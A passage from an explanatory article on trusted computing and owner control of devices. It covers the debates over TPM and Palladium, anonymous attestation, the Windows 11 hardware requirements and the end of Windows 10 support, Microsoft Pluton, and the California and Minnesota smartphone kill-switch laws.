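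Anderson gave the example of a law firm that wants to replace Microsoft Office. It can install a rival program, retrain its staff and convert its files. But if a thousand clients have sent it documents sealed to Office, it needs each client's permission to move them. He drew on an economic argument that a software business is worth about as much as it would cost all its customers to switch to a competitor. On that reasoning, a company that dominates its market can grow faster than the market only by locking its customers in more tightly.

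He conceded that owners could turn the technology off, but said they would then lose the keys to their files and perhaps access to their bank accounts. He also predicted censorship that would start with court orders to delete illegal pictures and spread to libel cases and political leaflets.

Richard Stallman, the founder of the Free Software Foundation, called the technology "treacherous computing" in his 2002 essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?* He imagined a boss emailing an employee an order to do something illegal, and the employee forwarding it to a reporter whose computer would not open it. He also feared that some versions of the technology would stop free operating systems from running. He thought that people acting individually would accept restricted software to read each other's documents, so they could resist only by organising.

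### The replies from IBM and Microsoft

David Safford, a researcher at IBM who said he spoke only for himself, defended the TPM but not Palladium. Anderson's 2002 text had claimed that the chip took charge when a PC started and checked the software against a list of revoked serial numbers. *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (Safford, 2002) answered that the chip executed nothing, only replied to requests, and had no such list. In 2003 Anderson described the chip as a passive monitor, but he presented this as a change in the design, not a correction.

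Safford thought digital copy protection was "stupid" but that it was absurd to condemn a chip because somebody might run a bad application on it. Governments had made a similar argument when they tried to ban encryption because terrorists could use it. He added that the chip was poorly suited to copy protection because its designers had not tried to protect it from an owner with laboratory tools.

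Peter Biddle, who had worked on Palladium at Microsoft since 1997, replied to critics in *Re: dangers of TCPA/palladium* (Biddle, 2002), a message to a cryptography mailing list. He wrote that Palladium could not keep anyone from running Linux, because it did not check the BIOS or Windows and its protected kernel might load days after the PC started. He added that a service could identify the protected program it was dealing with, but not what else was running. Microsoft (2003) later promised that owners alone would decide which programs ran, that the company would not build in "policing functions", and that outsiders could review the protected kernel's source code.

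These were good answers to the fear that PCs would run only approved software, but not to the fear of exclusion, because a service that can identify the program contacting it can turn away a competitor's. Some of the developers seem to have wanted this kind of control. *Palladium summary?*, a mailing-list message from July 2002, reports that some people on the project thought anyone who created digital information should be able to enforce any policy on its use. People who disliked the policy could refuse the information, which is reasonable for a film but much less so for a bank statement or a letter from the tax office.

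Bill Arbaugh, who co-wrote the 1997 paper behind the idea of a trusted start-up, saw no reason to reject Palladium just because a big company had started it. "The fundamental issue is giving users control," he said in eWEEK's *Palladium Debate Heats Up*. He had suggested that owners should be able to disable the TPM completely. Safford replied that IBM's customers could already do so in the BIOS, or unplug the chip, which sat on a small removable board.

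### Schoen's owner override

Seth Schoen, who later helped decode the yellow printer dots, thought three of Palladium's four features were useful and the fourth, attestation, needed one change. Owners could decline to send a report, but they could not send a false one. Schoen argued that being able to decline would help owners little if banks and websites demanded reports from everyone.

His solution, "Owner Override", would let an owner who was physically at the computer make it report whatever software the owner chose, such as the browser that a bank insisted on. A virus could not do this, because it could not prove that it was a person at the keyboard. A report would then prove only that nobody had changed the software without the owner's knowledge, not that it was unchanged. A company would count as the owner of its staff's PCs, so it could still check that employees ran approved software.

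Schoen listed the drawbacks of the override. Online games could not use attestation to catch cheats, and a project that ran calculations on strangers' computers could not be sure that the results were genuine. It would also be harder to protect people from their own mistakes. This last drawback is probably more serious than he suggested, because a fraudster who can talk a customer into revealing a password could also talk the customer through an override. But the proposal usefully separates two purposes of attestation. A bank could still usually check whether a virus had infected an honest customer's PC, but a company could no longer use attestation to control what the customer runs.

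The replies from Safford, Biddle and Microsoft all predate Schoen's report, so none of them deals with the override, which TPM makers did not adopt. Owners can sometimes get a similar result by attacking the TPM, though. Lacko and Švenda cite attacks in which someone with access to the hardware resets certain kinds of TPM while the computer is running and then feeds them false measurements.

### A permanent key and how to hide it

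A service can rely on a report only if it knows that a genuine TPM signed it. Each TPM has a permanent private key, the endorsement key, whose public half the manufacturer can certify. If the TPM signed every report with that key, services could track a computer as they could have with the Pentium III serial number, except that the owner could not forge the identifier.

Safford advised people worried about privacy to turn the endorsement key off. Microsoft planned to let software use the equivalent key in Palladium only with the owner's consent, and to let functions that could identify the machine run only once each time it was switched on. Anyone who wanted to use attestation still needed a way to prove that the chip was genuine without revealing which chip it was.

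Giving every TPM the same key would make them indistinguishable, but Camenisch (2007), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained*, points out that anyone who extracted the key could then share it and let others fake a TPM. The alliance first chose to use an intermediary called a privacy certification authority. The TPM creates a temporary key and uses its endorsement key to prove to the authority that it is genuine. The authority then certifies the temporary key, and the service sees only the certified key. However, if the authority shares its records with the service or leaks them, the service can identify the chip.

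In 2004 Ernie Brickell of Intel, Jan Camenisch of IBM and Liqun Chen of HP published Direct Anonymous Attestation, a method that avoids this weakness. The TPM obtains a certificate once for a secret number that it never reveals. Each time it signs a report, it proves mathematically that it holds a valid certificate for such a number, without showing the certificate. Even the body that issued the certificate cannot tell which TPM signed the report.

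The TPM also has to send the service a value N = ζ<sup>f</sup>, where ζ (zeta) is a number that both sides know. The calculation uses a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work back from N to *f*. What the service learns depends on ζ:

- If the TPM picks a new random ζ each time, the service learns that a genuine TPM signed the report, but not whether it has met that TPM before.
- If ζ comes from the service's name, the same TPM always sends that service the same N. The service can recognise a returning computer, but cannot match it with another service's records.

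For example, if a TPM's secret number *f* is 6 and N is the remainder when ζ^*f* is divided by 23, a bank whose ζ is 5 always receives 8, and a shop whose ζ is 7 always receives 4. Either could find *f* here by trying every possibility, but the real numbers are hundreds of digits long. If criminals extract a TPM's secret number and publish it, a service can calculate the N it would produce and reject any report that contains it.

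*Direct Anonymous Attestation* presents the choice between these modes as the user's. But Camenisch notes that a service may decide whether to accept a random ζ, so it could insist on recognising its visitors. The method also can't stop other software on the computer from adding an identifier to the message.

The alliance's successor, the Trusted Computing Group, included the method in version 1.2 of the TPM specification, and Intel's Enhanced Privacy ID for the Management Engine works on the same principle. The method answers the privacy objection much better than the utility Intel offered in 1999, but it does not address the objections of Anderson, Stallman and Schoen, because the service still learns what software the computer is running and can refuse it.

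### What Microsoft shipped

Palladium never arrived in the form Microsoft had described. In May 2004, CRN's *Microsoft Shelves NGSCB Project As NX Moves To Center Stage* reported that the company had dropped it for the time being. Product manager Mario Juarez insisted that it was "alive and kicking", according to eWEEK's *Microsoft* (2004). But he also said, according to Evers's *WinHEC* (2004), that Microsoft was reworking it because business customers and software makers did not want to rewrite their programs to use it.

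A year later, Microsoft told IT World Canada that Longhorn would include only TPM support and "secure startup", a feature for protecting the data on a lost laptop. Microsoft released the feature in Vista as BitLocker, which encrypts the disk and can seal the key to the TPM's registers. If a thief moves the disk to another computer or tampers with the start-up software, the TPM withholds the key, and the thief needs a separate recovery key. BitLocker doesn't report the measurements to anyone else, so the owner benefits from them without letting a website use them to refuse service.

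Juarez blamed the cost of rewriting software, and CRN also quotes him mentioning unexpectedly fast progress in chip security. He did not mention the protests. The protests may have made software companies more reluctant, but having to rewrite programs for hardware that hardly any customer owned was reason enough to hesitate.

TPMs spread quietly. Anderson noted that IBM had sold ThinkPad laptops with them since May 2002. At first they did little because Windows, as Microsoft acknowledged in 2003, had no built-in support for the then-current TPM version and relied on software from the PC's manufacturer. Many later PCs came with the TPM turned off in the BIOS, and Microsoft did not require one until Windows 11. Safford wrote that IBM had never recorded its chips' endorsement keys, because no customer had asked. Without those records, IBM could not have vouched for the chips to a remote service.

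By 2015 even Stallman had concluded that the TPMs in PCs were not dangerous, because they had failed as a tool for copy protection. He saw no immediate reason to leave them out of a computer. In 2022 he added that the threat had become "terrifyingly real". He wrote that the newer TPM 2.0 could support copy protection, and that Google already offered a service that let phone apps check for an official version of Android. Because of that check, some banking apps would not run on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android with less closed software.

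## Windows 11's TPM requirement and Microsoft Pluton

Windows 11, which Microsoft released in October 2021, was the first version of Windows to require a TPM for installation. Microsoft already expected PC makers to include one in new certified models, but people could install Windows 10 without one. The new requirements officially excluded hundreds of millions of working PCs, and consumer groups campaigned for years over what would happen to them. Microsoft also introduced Pluton during this period, a security processor it designed that can replace a separate TPM. Linux users were suspicious of it, and several PC makers were slow to adopt it.

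### What Windows 11 requires

To run Windows 11, a PC needs TPM 2.0, 4 gigabytes of memory, 64 gigabytes of storage and a processor on Microsoft's list. Its firmware must also support Secure Boot, which, unlike a TPM, blocks start-up software that lacks a trusted signature. Microsoft's *Windows 11 System Requirements* requires only that a PC be "Secure Boot capable", so the owner can install Windows 11 and leave Secure Boot off.

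The processor list starts roughly with Intel's eighth generation and AMD's Zen+ design, according to Acer's *What are the minimum system requirements for running Windows 11?* Some of the excluded PCs were less than five years old when Windows 11 came out. After complaints from testers, Microsoft added a few seventh-generation Intel processors in August 2021 but none from AMD's first Zen generation. Many excluded PCs had a TPM, because Intel had offered one in its Management Engine firmware since about 2013. Turning it on did not make these PCs eligible, since their processors were not on the list.

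Owners can bypass the requirements during installation, as Office Watch's *Windows 10 Support Extended Again* notes, but most people with older PCs have kept Windows 10.

### Microsoft's reasons and its numbers

Microsoft's *Update on Windows 11 minimum system requirements* (2021) defended the TPM mainly as a way to replace passwords. With Windows Hello, the owner enters a PIN or shows a face or fingerprint, and the TPM uses a secret stored in hardware to log in. A fake login page cannot capture that secret as it could a password. The TPM also stores disk encryption keys and can tie web logins to one machine. Microsoft chose TPM 2.0 over 1.2 because 2.0 supports newer and stronger encryption methods.

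Secure Boot was meant to stop malware that runs before Windows, when antivirus software cannot yet see it. Microsoft cited NotPetya, which did hundreds of millions of dollars of damage. The newer processors make it practical to isolate sensitive parts of Windows from the rest of the system. Microsoft did not require upgraders to turn this isolation on, but it wanted every Windows 11 PC to support it.

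These are sensible reasons, but Microsoft's statistics do little to support them. Among people testing Windows 11, PCs that did not meet the requirements had 52 per cent more kernel crashes than those that did. Microsoft said PCs that met them gave a 99.8 per cent crash-free experience. But the PCs that failed the requirements were older, and Microsoft itself attributed much of the reliability to modern drivers. It also reported 67 per cent fewer compromises at organisations that had replaced older login methods with passwordless or multi-factor ones, but organisations can make that change with security keys or phone apps, without using a TPM.

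Microsoft's *Stay secure with Windows 11, Copilot+ PCs and Windows 365* (2025) claims a 62 per cent drop in security incidents on new Windows 11 PCs compared with Windows 10 devices. The number comes from a survey that Microsoft commissioned, and the two groups of PCs differ in age and software as well as security hardware. Like the earlier figures, it does not isolate the effect of the TPM.

### How many PCs were affected

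The most widely quoted estimate, 400 million, comes from the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organisation that campaigns for repair laws. Heffernan (2023), in *PIRG petitions Microsoft to extend Windows 10 support*, reported it as up to 400 million of the billion Windows 10 devices then in use. U.S. PIRG told supporters in its appeal that about 40 per cent of PCs in use could not upgrade. The estimate therefore looks like 40 per cent of a round total rather than a count of machines.

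Estimates of the number of PCs affected vary widely. 404 Media's *The End of Windows 10 Support Is an E-Waste Disaster* put it at up to 42 per cent of Windows computers worldwide. That would be nearly 590 million of the more than 1.4 billion active Windows devices Microsoft counts, yet the same article also gives the number as 400 million. In December 2023, the market research firm Canalys made a narrower estimate that 240 million PCs, about a fifth of those in use, would become waste because they could not run Windows 11.

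PIRG's Nathan Proctor told 404 Media that 400 million computers would enter the waste stream. His claim was too strong, because a PC that cannot officially run Windows 11 can still run Windows 10 or Linux. In July 2026, *Microsoft Extends Free Windows 10 Security Updates to October 2027* (Mitchell, 2026) put Windows 10's share at about 25 per cent of the world's PCs, citing Ars Technica. Many owners had evidently kept their machines, though some could have upgraded to Windows 11 and chose not to.

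### The end of Windows 10 support

Microsoft stopped providing routine security fixes for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025. Microsoft's *Windows 10 support has ended on October 14, 2025* told owners that their PCs would still work but would be at greater risk from viruses and malware. Ending support does not remotely disable a PC, but without fixes the PC becomes steadily more dangerous to use online, and its owner cannot write them because the source code is secret.

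Campaigners gradually obtained better terms. PIRG delivered a petition with 20,000 signatures in 2023. In October 2024 Microsoft announced that consumers could buy a year of Extended Security Updates for $30, its first such offer to individuals. In June 2025 it also let them enrol without paying, by syncing their PC's settings to Microsoft's cloud or redeeming 1,000 points from its rewards scheme. Businesses paid $61 per device for the first year and more in later years, but could buy up to three years of updates.

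The free options did not satisfy PIRG. Its campaigner Lucas Rockett Gutterman pointed out to Windows Central that Microsoft would be writing the updates for at least three years anyway, and he called charging for them "a business decision, not a technical one". This argument is hard to answer, because most of the cost is in finding and fixing a flaw, and the same fix can go to both households and companies.

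In September 2025, Consumer Reports (2025), the American product-testing organisation, wrote to Microsoft that it was hypocritical to promote Windows 11 as essential for security while leaving hundreds of millions of machines more exposed. It also objected that consumers had to use products such as Bing or Xbox to earn the points. More than 16,000 consumers, 382 repair shops and non-profit organisations, and 83 politicians signed a new PIRG petition, according to heise online's *US petition calls for free security updates for Windows 10*.

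European consumers got better terms. Euroconsumers (2025), a group of national consumer organisations, had pressed Microsoft over the conditions, and in late September Microsoft agreed to give users in the European Economic Area a free year of updates without requiring them to sync settings or spend points. Euroconsumers welcomed this but promised to keep asking for free updates beyond 2026.

On 25 June 2026 Microsoft extended the consumer programme's end date from October 2026 to 12 October 2027, without a press release. Bissett (2026), in *Microsoft Moved the Windows 10 Deadline in a Footnote*, found the change in an editor's note on a year-old blog post and in an edit to another Microsoft page. PCs already enrolled remain covered automatically at no extra charge, and other owners can still join.

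Microsoft said only that customers would have more time to move to a new PC. James (2026) noted in *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates for a second year* that a memory shortage was pushing up PC prices, which may have mattered at least as much as the petitions. In *Triumph for Windows 10 users as Microsoft extends free support*, Gelling (2026) called the extension a win for consumers. Windows Central's *Critics on Microsoft extending Windows 10 support for free through 2027* reported that others asked whether Microsoft was admitting that Windows 11 wasn't good enough.

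The extension helps only people who enrol. On 8 September 2026 Microsoft released 966 fixes, including two for flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Bissett pointed out that a Windows 10 PC outside the programme received none of them. Microsoft had announced the extension in an editor's note, and an owner who never heard of the programme is in the position that campaigners warned about in 2023.

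Microsoft made concessions on the price and length of support but kept the hardware requirements. Consumer NZ, a New Zealand consumer organisation, doubted that the requirements were really about security, since they would leave so many PCs unprotected. The requirements can improve security on new PCs while worsening it on old ones, so Microsoft's reasons may have been sincere, but it counted only the improvement and left its customers to deal with the added risk on old PCs.

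### Owner control and game anti-cheat systems

Most people who complained about obsolescence wanted Windows 11 or its updates and could not get them. Another objection concerned owners who could install Windows 11 but did not want a TPM. In 2002, Safford could tell critics that IBM's customers were free to turn the chip off. Windows 11 owners may still be able to do so in the BIOS, but Microsoft now officially requires a TPM, and turning it off disrupts features that rely on it.

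The requirement also makes attestation more useful to other companies. In 2003, a service that refused PCs without a TPM would have lost nearly all its customers, but by the mid-2020s most PCs had one. According to Microsoft's documentation, employers can use its Intune service to check a PC's TPM records before letting the user open company documents. The employer usually owns the PC, so Schoen's owner override would have preserved this kind of attestation.

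Game companies use the TPMs in their customers' PCs to combat cheating. Riot Games began requiring TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot for its shooter *Valorant* on Windows 11 in 2021. Activision required both for *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* in 2025 and used Microsoft's attestation service to check players' PCs remotely. Some cheating programs load before Windows to hide from anti-cheat software, and Secure Boot makes this harder. A TPM's permanent key could also help a company recognise a banned player's PC after the player opens a new account.

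Honest players benefit because they meet fewer cheaters. But a player who turns off Secure Boot to run other software loses access to the game, even if that software has nothing to do with cheating. Schoen foresaw this conflict when he listed online games among the services his override would harm. The exclusion works the way Anderson and Stallman described, but it is milder than the ones they feared because people can live without a particular game more easily than without a bank account.

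### How Pluton differs from other TPMs

Microsoft announced Pluton with AMD, Intel and Qualcomm in November 2020 (Microsoft, 2020). It had developed the design for the 2013 Xbox One console and for Azure Sphere, its system for securing small connected devices. In a PC, Pluton is designed to protect keys and passwords, and it can do everything that a standard TPM does.

A separate TPM is a small chip on the motherboard, connected to the main processor by wires called a bus. When Windows unlocks an encrypted disk, the key may travel over that bus. A thief with the laptop can attach a probe to the wires and read the key, or change the messages as they pass. Pluton sits inside the processor, so it has no exposed wires to probe.

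This argument is strongest against separate TPM chips, which many PCs did not have. To save money, manufacturers often relied on the firmware TPM in Intel's or AMD's management processor, which, like Pluton, had no separate chip to tap. Pluton's advantage over a firmware TPM is that it doesn't share hardware with other programs, whose flaws might expose the keys.

| | Separate TPM | Firmware TPM | Pluton |
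|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | Its own chip | Intel's or AMD's management processor | A dedicated part of the main processor chip |
| Exposed bus to a TPM chip | Yes | No | No |
| Usual source of updates | The PC maker | The PC maker | Microsoft, through Windows Update |

*Understanding the Microsoft Pluton security processor* (Sakib, 2025) describes the usual design, in which Pluton, like the Management Engine, has its own small processor core, start-up code in ROM, signed firmware and private memory. The main processor can only send it requests through one dedicated connection. Intel and AMD chips implement this design differently, and on Qualcomm's Snapdragon X chips Pluton's functions run as programs on Qualcomm's own security processor.

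Microsoft writes Pluton's firmware. A copy is stored in the motherboard's flash chip, and Pluton loads it when the PC starts. If Windows Update has delivered a newer version, Windows loads that one during startup. Pluton rejects old versions with known flaws. For the AMD and Intel chips of 2024, Microsoft rebuilt the firmware in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. Such errors accounted for about 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities Microsoft had catalogued by 2019.

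### Which fears were justified

In January 2022, Lenovo announced the first laptops with Pluton, and critics worried that Microsoft would use it to keep other operating systems off PCs. Matthew Garrett, a free-software developer who blogs as mjg59 (2022), called these concerns "understandable but misplaced". He had long worked on making Linux start securely on PCs, so he had no obvious reason to defend Microsoft.

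Garrett argued that Pluton could not block an operating system because it had no information about the code on the main processor unless software provided it. He added that Microsoft could shut out Linux without a new processor by requiring PC makers to remove the option to turn off Secure Boot.

He also thought Microsoft's control of the firmware was mostly an improvement. When researchers found that TPMs made by Infineon produced weak encryption keys, the fix had to come from each PC maker, and owners of older machines might never get it. Microsoft could in theory send Pluton an update that gave away the owner's disk key, but Windows already has that key while it is running, so an owner who distrusts Microsoft that much should not use Windows. This is a good answer for people who run only Linux, but less comforting for someone who needs Windows for work and would rather not give Microsoft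 control of the security hardware too.

Garrett first replied that TPMs had offered attestation for two decades. After readers objected, he conceded that websites could in theory use it to reject free operating systems. He thought this unrealistic because start-up measurements vary too much between PCs for a strict rule to be practical, and because an owner could pass the request to another machine running the approved software. He added that nobody had bothered to use attestation this way.

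That last observation is out of date, since Activision now uses attestation to decide who may play. Game companies can avoid much of the variation that Garrett described by checking whether Secure Boot was on, which differs much less between PCs, instead of recognising every piece of firmware. His main point still holds, though, because an ordinary TPM is enough for these checks and Pluton adds nothing to them.

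In December 2022 Garrett tested Pluton on a Lenovo ThinkPad Z13. He reported in *Quick update on Pluton and Linux* (2022) that it was off when the laptop arrived and that the "Disabled" setting did seem to disable it. In that state, Windows could not detect Pluton or load its drivers. Once he turned it on, it appeared as two devices. One was a TPM with an unusual way of receiving commands, and he wrote a patch for Linux's driver so that Linux could use it. The purpose of the other was unclear, but the code he examined suggested that it acted only when the operating system instructed it to. He could not rule out that Microsoft would later give Pluton new capabilities.

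### The ThinkPads that would not start Linux

Linux users had a more practical problem in July 2022, when Garrett could not start Linux from a USB stick on the same model. OMG! Linux reported his finding that a Secure Boot setting was responsible, not Pluton, which was easy to blame because the laptop contained it.

Most Linux distributions boot using a small program called a shim. Microsoft signs the shim with a key it uses for other companies' software, and the shim checks the rest of the system against the distribution's own key. A PC accepts the shim only if its firmware trusts the certificate for Microsoft's third-party key. According to a Lenovo guide, starting in 2022 Microsoft required manufacturers to disable that certificate by default on Secured-core PCs, its category for machines with extra protection below the operating system.

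The owner can allow the certificate in the BIOS menu's Secure Boot settings. OMG! Linux's *Phew, You CAN Use Secure Boot Linux on New Lenovo ThinkPads* called the extra step "unfair and unnecessary". Trusting fewer keys gives an attacker fewer signed programs to exploit, so the setting had some security value for people who used only Windows. But a newcomer to Linux who sees an unexplained failure may well conclude that the laptop cannot run it. Microsoft's default therefore made switching to Linux harder, though still possible. Pluton was not involved, because it was off.

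### How PC makers received Pluton

Lenovo shipped seven ThinkPad models with AMD's Ryzen 6000 processors and left Pluton off by default on all of them. Thurrott's *Lenovo Will Not Enable Microsoft’s Pluton Processor by Default* reports that Lenovo told The Register customers could turn it on themselves. AMD said its model BIOS let users choose whether to enable Pluton. Linux users were not reassured when Microsoft called Linux an "unsupported scenario" for Pluton because it was concentrating on Windows 11.

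Dell at first declined to use Pluton, telling CRN in March 2022 that it "does not align with our hardware security approach" in its business PCs, though Dell would keep evaluating it (*Microsoft Pluton Is Getting Hammered By Intel vPro*). Intel left Pluton out of its 12th-generation processors and said its own firmware TPM was equivalent. One reseller told CRN that most of his clients had never heard of Pluton. This reluctance probably had little to do with privacy protests, since Dell and Intel had spent years building and selling their own security features, and few customers were asking for Microsoft's.

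The first PCs with Pluton on by default were Acer's TravelMate P4 and Spin P4 business laptops in May 2022, according to Microsoft (2022). Adoption then spread with new processors. heise online's *Microsoft security controller Pluton is also coming to Intel Core* reported in 2024 that Intel had followed AMD and Qualcomm, although Microsoft had still not fully documented the technology. Microsoft also announced that year that Pluton would be on by default in all Copilot+ PCs, its category for computers that can run AI features locally. By May 2025, even Dell was listing business PCs in a support page titled *Pluton Security Processor Details are not Displayed in Windows Settings*.

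As of 2026, Microsoft lists Pluton on AMD's Ryzen 6000 to 9000 and Ryzen AI processors, Intel's Core Ultra 200V and newer Series 3 chips, and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8cx Gen 3 and Snapdragon X. PC manufacturers can use Pluton as the TPM, run it beside a separate TPM or leave it off. Microsoft says manufacturers also decide whether owners get a setting to enable it.

Some owners cannot disable Pluton. In *Framework AMD*, a discussion on the forum of the laptop maker Framework, users complained that the BIOS had no option to turn it off, and one said this had stopped their company from switching to Framework laptops. Framework sells to people who want to repair and control their own machines, so its customers are unusually likely to look for the setting. Most buyers of a Copilot+ PC will never open that menu, so they will keep Microsoft's default.

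## Smartphone kill-switch laws

In 2013 and 2014, US prosecutors and police chiefs campaigned to require manufacturers to build a kill switch into every phone. Minnesota passed a mild law in May 2014, and California passed a much stricter one in August. By then Apple had already added a kill switch to the iPhone, and some cities were reporting fewer iPhone robberies, so the laws' effect is hard to separate from what the feature would have done anyway.

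### How activation locking works

Apple introduced its version, Activation Lock, with iOS 7 in September 2013. It works like this:

1. The owner signs in to an Apple account and turns on Find My iPhone. Apple's server records that the account is tied to the phone's hardware identity.
2. A thief takes the phone and erases it to get past the passcode.
3. The phone restarts as if it were new. Before anyone can use it, it has to send its identity to Apple's server and get permission to activate.
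4. The server finds the identity in its records and requires the owner's account name and password.
5. Without them, the server refuses and the phone stays on its set-up screen. If the owner gets the phone back, the password makes it work again.

Owners could already erase a lost phone remotely, but a thief could block the command by keeping the phone offline. London police pursuing a suspect recently recovered six phones wrapped in foil, which blocks the signal. Foil does not defeat an activation lock, because the lock is recorded on a server that an erased phone must contact before it will work.

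Other companies had their own versions. The *Joint Report on Smartphone Antitheft Functionality*, which phone makers and network operators wrote for Minnesota's legislature, describes Samsung's Reactivation Lock as similar to Apple's, but only some models had it and the owner had to turn it on. Qualcomm offered phone makers a lock in the chip that replacing the phone's software would not remove.

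Network operators had tried to make stolen phones worthless by refusing them service. Before connecting a phone, they check its IMEI number against a list of stolen handsets. US operators completed a shared database for 4G phones in November 2013. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 962* (2014), a briefing for California's senators, noted that the database depended on owners reporting thefts and that stolen phones kept their value in countries whose operators did not use it. A listed phone can also still use Wi-Fi. Activation locking works in every country but, unlike IMEI reporting, requires the owner to act before the theft.

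### The campaign and the industry's pledge

New York Attorney General Eric Schneiderman and San Francisco District Attorney George Gascón led the campaign. Their main argument was economic. Mark Leno, the state senator who introduced California's bill, said that the state already had serious penalties for robbery but more thefts than the police could handle, so the best deterrent was to make stolen phones worthless. In 2012, more than half of the robberies in San Francisco and three-quarters of those in Oakland involved a mobile device.

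Some of the campaign's numbers were much weaker. Tom's Guide's *California Kill-Switch Law Based on Garbage Research* traced a claim about 113 smartphones a minute to an infographic from a company that sold phone insurance. That rate is about 59 million phones a year, whereas Consumer Reports' survey estimate for 2013 was about 4.5 million, including phones lost and never recovered.

CTIA, the US wireless industry's trade association, opposed the idea. Computerworld reported that it told the Federal Communications Commission in 2013 that a permanent kill switch carried very serious risks, including misuse by hackers. Schneiderman and Gascón called the industry's rejection "highly disturbing". CTIA's warning was reasonable for a permanent switch, since one malicious command could destroy a phone. The warning applied much less to Activation Lock, which the owner can undo with a password.

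On 15 April 2014 CTIA (2014) announced a voluntary pledge covering phone models first made after July 2015. Phone makers would offer a free tool that could erase the owner's data, make the phone unusable to anyone else, prevent reactivation as far as was technically feasible, and reverse all this if the owner recovered the phone. The companies that signed included Apple, Samsung, Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile (Collins, 2014, *Wireless industry makes anti-theft commitment*).

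The pledge allowed the tool to be either preloaded or downloadable, which disappointed the police. According to HuffPost, they wanted a lock that was on by default because they thought few people would turn it on themselves. Consumer Reports' surveys supported this view. Even in its survey for 2014, only 46 per cent of smartphone owners protected their screens with a four-digit PIN or something stronger.

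By August, the makers of 97 per cent of the smartphones sold in the US had dropped their opposition to California's bill, according to a statement from Gascón's office that the Consumer Federation of California reproduced. CTIA still opposed it, and the office suggested that insurance companies were hiding behind CTIA to protect their profits. William Duckworth, a statistician at Creighton University, had estimated that kill switches could save US consumers $3.4 billion on replacement phones and insurance. This gave insurers a financial stake in the bill, but it does not show that CTIA was acting for them.

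### What the two laws require

Minnesota's governor signed the legislature's *Chapter 241--S.F.No. 1740* on 14 May 2014, a month after the industry's pledge. Like the pledge, the law accepts a downloadable tool, but it does not say what the tool must do. MPR News' *Will the “kill switch” cellphone law help Minnesotans?* (2014) relayed The Verge's complaint that the law did not require a kill switch.

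The act is much stricter with dealers who buy used phones. They must record the seller's identity document, film the seller, pay by mailed cheque or electronic transfer, and refuse to buy from anyone under 18. A dealer who intentionally breaks these rules commits a misdemeanour.

California's Assembly passed SB 962 by 53 votes to 20 on 7 August. The law now appears as *Section 22761* of the California Business and Professions Code (2017). Both states' requirements apply to phones made from 1 July 2015.

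| | Minnesota | California |
|---|---|---|
| What the phone must have | A free anti-theft function, preloaded or downloadable | A lock that blocks calls, texts, web browsing and apps, and survives a factory reset |
| Default state | Not specified | The phone must prompt the owner to turn the lock on during set-up |
| Owner's right to opt out | Not specified | At any time |
| Penalty | None in the section on phones | $500 to $2,500 for each phone knowingly sold in breach of the law |
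| Limit on government use | None | The rules for cutting off telephone service |

A locked phone in California must still be able to call 911 and receive emergency alerts. Only the owner, or someone the owner has chosen, may turn the lock off. The penalty applies to retail sales, and only the attorney general, a district attorney or a city attorney can sue for it. Models introduced before 2015 are exempt if their makers could not reasonably adapt them.

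The California law's rule on the default setting is a compromise between the police and the industry. Phones do not have to arrive locked to an account, but every buyer must choose whether to turn the lock on. Apple went further than this before either state's requirement applied. Consumer Reports' *Smartphone thefts drop as kill switch usage grows* (2015) says that Activation Lock became a default feature with the iPhone 6 in autumn 2014. Many people had expected Android 5.0 to include the lock in late 2014, but manufacturers did not implement it, presumably because of performance problems. If the laws changed what companies did, they probably affected Android phones more than iPhones.

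### Who else could use the switch

EFF agreed that anti-theft technology could help but opposed making it compulsory. In a letter to the Assembly, EFF (2014) argued that phone owners could already choose from more than 30 security apps, and that a legal requirement might entrench a worse solution chosen by the manufacturer. This concern looks overstated, because an app that a thief can erase by resetting the phone offers less protection than a lock that survives the reset.

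EFF's more serious objection was that police and criminals could also use a function capable of disabling every phone sold in California. Owners could opt out, but EFF pointed out that people rarely change default settings. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2014) had raised a similar concern about an earlier Minnesota bill, which would have required the switch to work even on a phone that was turned off. The final Minnesota law left out that requirement.

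EFF had in mind a local example from 2011, when BART, the Bay Area's transit agency, cut off mobile service in its stations during protests. BART and its police department are both on the official list of SB 962's supporters.

California responded to the BART shutdown with section 7908 of its Public Utilities Code, and SB 962 applied the same limits to the kill switch. Section 7908, as published on Public.Law, required an agency to get a court order before interrupting someone's service. A judge had to find that there was probable cause of unlawful use, that the public faced serious and immediate danger, and that the interruption was narrow enough to protect free speech. In an extreme emergency an agency could act first, but it normally had to apply for the order within six hours. EFF objected that SB 962 would give the police the technical means to cut people off, when section 7908 had already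 given them a legal procedure for doing so.

The California Legislature's *Government interruption of communications* (2017) repealed Section 7908 and put similar rules in the Penal Code, adding a right to challenge an interruption in court. But a copy of SB 962 that LegalFina was publishing in late 2025 still referred to the old section. A court might well apply the new rules anyway. A lawyer could also argue that locking a handset does not interrupt a "communication service", the phrase the new rules use. Those rules cover state and local governments in California, but not federal agencies or foreign governments.

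The phone makers told Minnesota that an iPhone locks or erases itself only at the user's command. But that command passes through Apple's server, so owners have to trust Apple not to send one on anyone else's behalf. Owners already had to trust Apple in this way in 2013, before any state required a lock.

Neither state's kill-switch law makes companies publish the requests they get from officials, so it is difficult to check whether governments have misused the function as EFF feared. The Penal Code rules require an agency to notify the affected customer, if it knows who that is, and usually to post a notice online after an emergency interruption. These notices would leave a record of lawful use, but an agency that abused the function might not give them. BART's method of cutting off the network is simpler for silencing a crowd, since it affects every phone in the area. A kill switch is better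 suited to targeting one person, because it also stops the phone from working over Wi-Fi.

### Whether the lock reduced theft

The most widely quoted figures cover the year after Apple introduced Activation Lock. Fortune's *Those ‘kill switches’ on smartphones are working* (2015) reported that iPhone thefts fell by 40 per cent in San Francisco and 25 per cent in New York, and that smartphone theft in London fell by half. Neither state's requirement was in force yet, so these figures are evidence about Activation Lock, not the laws.

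San Francisco's numbers are the most informative, because they allow a comparison between iPhones and other phones. SFBay gives the totals for all smartphones and for iPhones, and subtracting one from the other gives the rest:

| Robberies in San Francisco | 2013 | 2014 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhones | 1,559 | 936 | −40% |
| Other smartphones | 809 | 792 | −2% |
| All smartphones | 2,368 | 1,728 | −27% |

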